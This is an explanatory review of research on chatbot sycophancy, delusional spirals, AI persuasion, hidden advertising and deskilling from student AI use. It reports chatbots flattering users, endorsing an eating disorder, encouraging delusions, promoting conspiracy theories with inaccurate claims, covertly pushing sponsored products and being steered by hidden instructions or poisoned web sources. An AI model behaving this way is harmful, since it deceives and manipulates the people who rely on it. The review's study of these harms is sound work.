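In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

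The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. That fits the theory, but the company changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, so it's impossible to tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

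OpenAI's checks before the launch also relied partly on what users liked. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it approved. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy before future launches. Users' approval was a poor safeguard because people can like an answer long before they find out it was bad advice.

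### Training a model to be warmer

A developer can also make a model more sycophantic while trying only to make it friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

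The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 8.6 points more often on the medical questions. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.) The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user mentioned a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." So if a woman tells a warm chatbot that she is miserable with back pain and thinks ibuprofen is fine, her sadness and her belief about ibuprofen may both make a wrong answer more likely.

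Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether any extra training would have done the same harm. They trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, and these did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one of the smallest models. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

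### Does agreement change what people think?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other members vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the vote had gone against the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Because of how the posts were chosen, this figure doesn't show how much more lenient the models were than an ordinary friend.

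"Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence" reports an experiment in which 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed what the person had done or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two other experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply.

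Making the replies friendlier or labelling them as written by a person instead of AI did not change how much the agreement swayed people's judgment. Participants rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the agreeable chatbot making people surer and how much from the critical one making them doubt themselves. Nobody had established who was at fault in the disputes discussed in the live conversations, so some people may have been correct to feel more in the right.

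Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a better comparison for political views in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people on topics such as gun control and abortion. In the first experiment, some of the 1,083 participants discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated or questioned their views, while a control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*).

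*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that an agreeable chatbot made people's views 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.0 points, while a disagreeable chatbot made views 2.3 points less extreme. These are small changes after a short conversation. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation. The facts made people's views more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. People in the study by Rathje and colleagues preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. Someone who mistakes an agreeable chatbot for an unbiased one will count its agreement as independent evidence, as the woman did when she doubled her odds.

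### Agreeable advice can still bring people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared sycophantic advice with no advice and found a different pattern. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or what to forecast for the stock market. They first indicated which way they were leaning. Some discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it, and others decided alone.

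The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the chatbot. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the advice would push people further apart. People who used the chatbot were also somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

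In another condition, the researchers instructed the chatbot to be much more sycophantic. This weakened the convergence, but people still didn't end up further apart than those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, discount it and learn from the information that comes with it, and that extra flattery has an effect because it exceeds what they are used to.

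The results seem to conflict partly because the researchers compared different things.

| Study | What they compared the agreeable chatbot with | Effect of the agreeable chatbot | Did people prefer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A chatbot that disapproved | Surer they were right, less willing to make amends | Yes |
| Rathje and colleagues | A disagreeable chatbot, and a chat about pets | More extreme and more certain views | Yes, over the disagreeable one |
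| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary chatbot | No chatbot | Opposing groups moved closer together | – |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, extra sycophancy | The ordinary chatbot | Groups moved less close together | No |

People may like a chatbot that mostly takes their side but find one that always does so less useful. How much they want agreement probably also depends on the subject. A person deciding how to invest has little reason to resist a good argument, while a person describing a quarrel with a sister may badly want to hear that the sister was wrong. The chatbot also has only the user's account of the quarrel, so it has fewer useful facts to offer against the user's view.

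### Would a perfectly rational user be safe?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who updates her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. She wants to know which of two claims is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and begins at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

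1. She states an opinion, choosing at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, it replies sycophantically with whatever best supports her opinion, even if it has to make this up. Otherwise it picks one of the facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief.

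The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of π, and counted how often she became at least 99% sure of the false claim. If she assumes that the chatbot is impartial, each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%). To reach 99%, she therefore needs 12 more replies in favour of the false claim than against it.

The user almost never became sure of something false when the chatbot was impartial. She did so in half of the conversations when it was always sycophantic, because the opinion she voiced first was equally likely to be true or false and the chatbot reinforced it from then on. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, the risk was measurably higher than with the impartial chatbot. The chatbot was not trying to convince her of anything, and in other conversations it made her just as sure of the truth.

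Knowing about sycophancy only partly protected simulated users. Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who understands how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and tries to work out how often this one is being sycophantic. She went wrong much less often than an uninformed user. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was easier to detect, so she learned to ignore it.

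Restricting the chatbot to facts also helped, but it could still choose the ones that suited the user's opinion. The informed user was at greater risk from selected facts than from invented ones, probably because selection was harder to detect. This matches Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme.

The simulation leaves out much of what protects real people. Chandra and colleagues treat its ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist sycophancy, but the reasoner's only source is the chatbot. An ordinary person who calls a pharmacist could do better. The researchers also cite an estimate, from a study by Fanous and others, that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time. As Iyer explains, that study also counted cases where a chatbot gave in to a user who was right. Those cases don't mislead anyone, so the estimate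 is probably too high for this purpose.

### Delusions that develop over long conversations

Some users have come to believe far stranger things than a mistake about a painkiller. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men carried on even after they began to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them.

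The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people harmed by AI, had documented almost 300 such cases when Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper. Reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths, and families had filed five wrongful death lawsuits against AI companies.

Chat logs are the most useful evidence about individual cases because a complete log shows whether the user or the chatbot first suggested an idea, and whether the chatbot ever objected. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Journalists had independently confirmed some of the events. Cases like these show that chatbots sometimes encourage delusions.

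The chat logs from these 19 people can't establish how often chatbots reinforce delusions. The participants volunteered for a study about harm, some through the Human Line Project or journalists, so users whose chatbots had talked them out of a strange idea had little reason to take part. The logs also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A person who is already becoming delusional may spend whole nights talking to a chatbot because of the delusion, and drugs or lack of sleep may also contribute.

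Company statistics cover far more people but have similar limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has pointed out that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". Suppose a company with a billion users found signs of delusional thinking in 0.1% of them in one week. The chatbot would have added 100,000 cases overall if 0.09% of users would have shown the same signs without it, and none if 0.1% would have.

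The count could also be wrong. A company would need software to search so many conversations, and the software might flag a novelist's draft or a question from a worried relative. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, about half of the million would be false alarms. It would also miss people who kept their beliefs to themselves. A company could still use such a figure to estimate how many conversations may need a more careful reply, but not to determine what caused them.

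### How sycophantic are current models?

Current models are still sycophantic, but researchers define sycophancy differently, so no single score captures how sycophantic they are. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. This is some evidence against the fear that competition for users is making models more flattering, though the test covered only the first reply in a conversation.

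Long conversations need a different test. *DelusionEval* (2026) cut transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals into 677 conversation histories, gave these to current models and examined how each model continued. The models still showed behaviour typical of such spirals. Because each model takes over a conversation that another chatbot has already led astray, the test doesn't show whether that model would have let the conversation go that far itself.

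Information about the user can also make a chatbot more likely to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit inappropriate agreement. Such agreement rose by 7 percentage points when a profile of the user was included just before the message. It also rose after an earlier conversation with a different person, but fell slightly after a long analytical text, so the length of the added text can't explain the increase. For the woman with back pain, the chatbot's memory could prompt a warning about warfarin but also make it more likely to tell her that one tablet won't hurt.

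## How can others exploit the trust people place in chatbots?

Anyone who controls what a chatbot writes can use it to change what people believe or buy, often without them noticing. In experiments, chatbots instructed to persuade have shifted political opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale, strengthened belief in conspiracy theories, and led most shoppers to choose a sponsored book. Most of the effect on political opinions fades within months. The same methods can also correct false beliefs.

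### A thermostat for beliefs

Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, compares a persuasive chatbot to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house and adjusts the heating until the house reaches the temperature the owner set. A company or government could likewise set a belief or a purchase as the chatbot's target. The chatbot would make an argument, observe the user's reaction, adjust its approach and try again.

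Suppose a company that sells herbal painkillers runs the chatbot that the woman with back pain uses. Unlike a television advertisement, the chatbot can respond to what she says. It can mention a discount if she objects to the price, and reassure her if she worries about her warfarin.

Salespeople already work this way, but Rosenberg expects AI to be better at it. An AI system could draw on personal data, remember which arguments have worked on each user, and read emotions from a person's voice, face and pupils. Rosenberg therefore wants regulators to consider banning platforms from using people's emotional reactions to persuade them.

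In 2023 this risk was mostly a prediction. Researchers have since tested whether conversation persuades better than a fixed message, whether personal data helps, and whether AI can persuade better than skilled humans. The large experiments used typed text, so they don't show how persuasive a chatbot could be if it could respond to someone's facial expressions.

### Personal details or more claims?

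In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

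GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more. This fits Rosenberg's argument, but a conversation contains far more information than 200 words, so the difference may not come from adapting to the user. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

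When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about participants or trained them on it, persuasion rose by only 0.43 points on average, and by less than one point with every method. These figures measure only the benefit of knowing about someone in advance, since even a model without a profile could read what the participant typed. There were good reasons to expect a larger effect. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out that tailoring messages used to require profiling people and writing something for each of them, work that language models could largely remove.

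The number of factual claims mattered more. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Most of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate ones. With instructions to use facts, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive conditions:

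| | Average conversation | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | About 1 | Between 6 and 7 |

False claims don't seem to be more persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, offers a simpler explanation in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, which is that a chatbot that needs many facts will eventually "run out of good ones".

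### Can AI out-persuade experts?

AI can be more persuasive than expert humans in typed conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of people who had good reason to try hard. The strongest group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

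| Who did the persuading | Change in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers (in a separate experiment) | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 points |
| AI without those limits | 13.9 points |

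The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Rosenberg was right that AI would out-persuade people, but its advantage seems to come from how much it can write, since the limited AI lost that advantage even though it could still respond to everything the other person wrote.

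Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up".

In another experiment, AI also persuaded people to give away real money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

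### Chatbots and voters

Lin and others ran experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, this was four times the effect of traditional video advertisements in the two previous elections.

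The shifts reached about ten points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. In The Star's *Studies* (2025), Rand estimates that about one in ten respondents there changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. People don't always vote as they say they will, so the effect on actual votes could be smaller. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade.

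The chatbot persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to facts. A campaign could therefore spread false claims through a chatbot even after instructing it to be truthful.

### Can chatbots spread conspiracy theories as well as correct them?

In 2024, Costello and others reported that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot used evidence to answer the reasons each person gave for their belief, which a leaflet can't do. The result was encouraging because many psychologists had thought evidence rarely changes such beliefs.

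Some believers still resisted. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) examined the transcripts and found that resistance was especially important among the participants most invested in a theory. Some of them dismissed the chatbot as gullible, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". People can trust a chatbot less because they attribute human traits to it.

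Later experiments tested whether chatbots could also strengthen such beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The table shows the change in belief on a 100-point scale.

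| Model | When told to promote the theory | When told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In most of these tests, the truth had no clear advantage on average. Standard GPT-4o's safeguards did little to stop it from promoting the theories. GPT-5.2, however, usually argued against the theory it had been told to promote, and people's belief in the theory fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other companies' models in the test mostly complied.

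Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to mislead people by about two-thirds. It could still mislead them by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Fact-checkers find this hard to challenge because each statement is true.

People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose more among people the chatbot had misled than among those it had corrected. A dishonest chatbot may therefore gain trust from the people it deceives, at least until they find out.

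More encouragingly, when a second conversation immediately corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Promoting a theory also had little effect on what people said they would post online, whereas arguing against one made them much less willing to share posts that supported it.

### False memories and false headlines

A chatbot can also change what people think they saw. In an experiment by Chan and others, 200 people watched a video of a robbery, and most of them then answered questions, some of them misleading. One group answered a chatbot that confirmed and elaborated on their mistakes. This group formed about three times as many false memories as people who were not questioned, and about 1.7 times as many as people who answered a written survey. The survey is the fairer comparison, because misleading questions can distort memory without any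 AI.

Danry and others tested how AI explanations affect judgments of true and false news headlines. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than an incorrect verdict without an explanation did. Explanations with faulty logic were less convincing, apparently because participants noticed the bad reasoning. They may not notice that an explanation is false if its logic is sound.

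### Who can steer an answer without the user seeing it?

Developers can steer answers through training. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The newer version moved opinions by 3.5 points more, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. There is no evidence that OpenAI intended either change. A developer that wanted to influence people could make a similar change, and users would still see the same product name.

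Operators can use hidden instructions to steer a chatbot's answers. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed because the replies were out of place. An instruction to recommend one brand of painkiller whenever somebody mentioned back pain would be much harder to spot.

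Outsiders can influence a chatbot's answers without access to the chatbot, by publishing pages that it uses as sources. Four chatbots came to repeat claims about bixonimania, an apparently invented disease, in this way. Someone who wanted to sell a treatment could exploit the same weakness.

Advertisers can pay to reach chatbot users. Users can at least see that something is for sale when advertisements appear beside the answer, but promotion within the answer itself is harder to recognize.

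### Do people notice advertising inside answers?

Most people don't notice when a chatbot favours sponsored products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked one in five books at random to be "sponsored". Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the average share of a person's guesses that were right, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

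| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average score for spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

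The chat format made little difference. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, people chose them about as often as on the search page. The large increase came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. Labels and a warning did not clearly reduce it, which matters because advertising rules often rely on disclosure. Hiding the aim made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books more often than with either version that only changed the order of the books.

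The shoppers may not have lost much. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. When the researchers offered people a dollar instead of their book, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. Only about 5% more of them gave it up after learning about the sponsorship.

Real advertisers might pay to promote something worse or more expensive. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently encouraged it. A sponsored painkiller could also harm the woman with back pain if it interacted with her warfarin.

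*LLMAdBench* (2026) describes another study in which users often failed to recognise personalised advertisements in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred the answers that did not disclose the advertising. A company that judged its advertising only by user satisfaction could therefore end up hiding it.

Advertising in chatbots is now a large business. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and by the end of August they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which covered 89 countries. The income helps pay for the free version, which gives people access to a chatbot they might not otherwise have. Google had already extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop computers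 in May 2025.

OpenAI says that its advertisements are separate from ChatGPT's answers and don't influence them, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). If so, ChatGPT's advertising works differently from the persuasive chatbot in the book experiment. Users have to trust the company on this, because a single recommendation looks the same whether or not somebody paid for it.

### Does the influence last?

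Much of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 political experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers checked about four and a half months later.

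Participants in these experiments had usually talked to the chatbot for only a few minutes. Someone who uses one every day could hear the same message again before the first effect wore off, but none of these experiments followed people through months of repeated persuasion.

People can also ignore a chatbot that tries to persuade them. Researchers paid the participants in these studies, and the conversations in the 2026 political experiments had a median length of 14 minutes. Few people would choose to argue about policy for that long with a campaign's chatbot. But a chatbot can bring up politics when a user asks about something else. In Science News, the psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines a chatbot telling someone who asks about dinner that the dish is a candidate's favourite.

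Distrust offers some protection, but it also makes accurate information less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the chatbot was biased against their party. The strongest version of this warning reduced the correction's effect by 28%, and participants argued back more. A politician who wants voters to keep a false belief could therefore benefit from calling an accurate chatbot biased.

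## Does relying on chatbots weaken people's own judgment?

It can, mainly when people let a chatbot do the thinking that would have taught them something. In randomised experiments, students who could get answers from a chatbot sometimes did worse once they had to work alone, but others learned more with AI than without it. There is less evidence on whether AI erodes skills people already have, and the best of it comes from doctors using a tool that isn't a chatbot.

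### Handing over a task, a judgment or a belief

The woman who takes warfarin hands over a *task* if she asks a chatbot to find the leaflet's section on other medicines and then reads it herself. She hands over a *judgment* if she asks whether to take ibuprofen and does what the chatbot recommends. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a further step called *belief offloading*, with three conditions:

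1. **Uptake.** The person adopts a belief at least partly because of what an AI system produced.
2. **Formation.** She reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. **Integration.** The belief lasts and guides her in other situations.

In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and comes to be seen as "posh", though their own values would have led them to the cheaper ALDI. If the chatbot had described prices and quality without recommending a shop, the newcomer would have relied on it only for the search and made the choice themselves.

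The paper is conceptual and has no data. It first requires all three conditions but later allows that the first two may be enough. A bigger problem is that the conditions also fit ordinary learning. If a chatbot warns the woman about ibuprofen and she avoids it from then on, she meets all three and is safer as a result. Guingrich and colleagues capture the danger better with their description of someone who maintains a belief because an AI system keeps affirming it. Deferring to a good source can be rational, but this person may have no way to tell when the source is wrong.

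Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik (2025), in *Talking and Thinking with AI*, worry more about habits than about single beliefs, because a chatbot can deprive people of practice in comparing sources. It takes experiments to find out whether people get worse at something when they stop practising it.

### Students who could get answers

Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and others with 994 high-school students, some of whom practised maths with one of two tutors built on GPT-4. Students who used the ordinary version did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version designed to protect learning raised practice scores by 127% and avoided most of the later loss. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that avoiding that loss is not evidence of a gain over students who had no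 AI.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar loss within 15 minutes. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems, but lost access without warning before the last three. All participants could skip problems, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

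| Experiment | People analysed | Last problems solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm, because the researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak solvers with AI could pass that test. The second experiment fixed this, and the loss shrank to six percentage points. The difference in skipping in the second experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

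In the second experiment, 61% of the participants given AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the last problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Those who hadn't used the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% for participants who were never given it. Having a chatbot and not using it can't improve anyone's skill with fractions, so some of these differences probably reflect who chose to use it, even though the groups had similar pretest scores.

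People were also tested within minutes and faced no penalty for wrong answers. Those without AI had just practised on about a dozen fractions, while many in the AI group had practised on very few. The AI group may therefore have missed a chance to improve rather than lost an ability.

### Students who learned more with AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The AI group also broke the test's rules more often, which may account for about a fifth of the gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group still scored 3.9 points higher and wrote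 better essays unaided, though both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Purpose-built tutors have also done well. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* describes a randomised study by Kestin and others in which physics undergraduates learned more from an AI tutor than from active-learning classes. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants. That result describes students who were trying, because the study excluded sessions with low effort or frequent switching between browser tabs.

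Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments, enough to move a student from the middle of a group to about the 58th percentile. Some earlier estimates were much higher, including a gain of 0.867 in a meta-analysis that was later withdrawn, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). Critics found that the meta-analysis's own chart implied a gain of about 0.5 and that it had included a retracted study.

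### Thirty months of homework

Many of these experiments were short, and the researchers often controlled how students used AI. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) instead followed 26,811 secondary-school students in a Chinese county over 30 months, as about 80% of them took up AI on their own. It measured how students' results changed after they started using AI, compared with the results of students who never did.

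After six months, homework scores had risen by 18% and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. But scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%, enough to lower an average mark of 70 to 56. On entrance exams, the average loss for all users was about 7%, but it reached 18% to 24% among the few who had started at least two years earlier.

A student who loses interest in school might start using AI and stop studying at the same time, and Strömberg and colleagues would then attribute the whole decline to AI. They reply that students also lose interest without AI, yet only five students who weren't using it had a drop of more than 20% over six months. That makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to lost interest. The dates when students started using AI are less certain, because students reported them afterwards.

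The losses were concentrated among the 81% of users who finished their homework suspiciously fast and got high marks. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam scores. This helps reconcile the study with Contractor and Reyes, whose students spent about the same time learning with or without AI. A chatbot may make an hour of study more productive but still reduce learning if students use it to study less.

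Two often-cited studies from 2025 are weaker evidence. Kosmyna and others recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. Strömberg and colleagues report that ChatGPT users remembered their own arguments less well and showed less brain connectivity while writing. The sample was small, and low connectivity during a task may only mean that the person is doing less work. Lee and others surveyed 319 knowledge workers, and those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking. Koch adds that workers with more confidence in their own abilities reported more critical thinking. Both findings are self-reported, and thinking less about a routine email may be sensible.

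### Can experts lose a skill they already have?

The most direct evidence of *deskilling*, the loss of an existing skill, comes from a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland (Budzyń and others, 2025). The doctors performed colonoscopies, using a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. The centres introduced AI to point out possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. According to Scientific American, the researchers think continuous exposure to AI can make doctors less motivated and focused.

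Factors other than lost skill could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patients differed between the two periods. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become less skilled.

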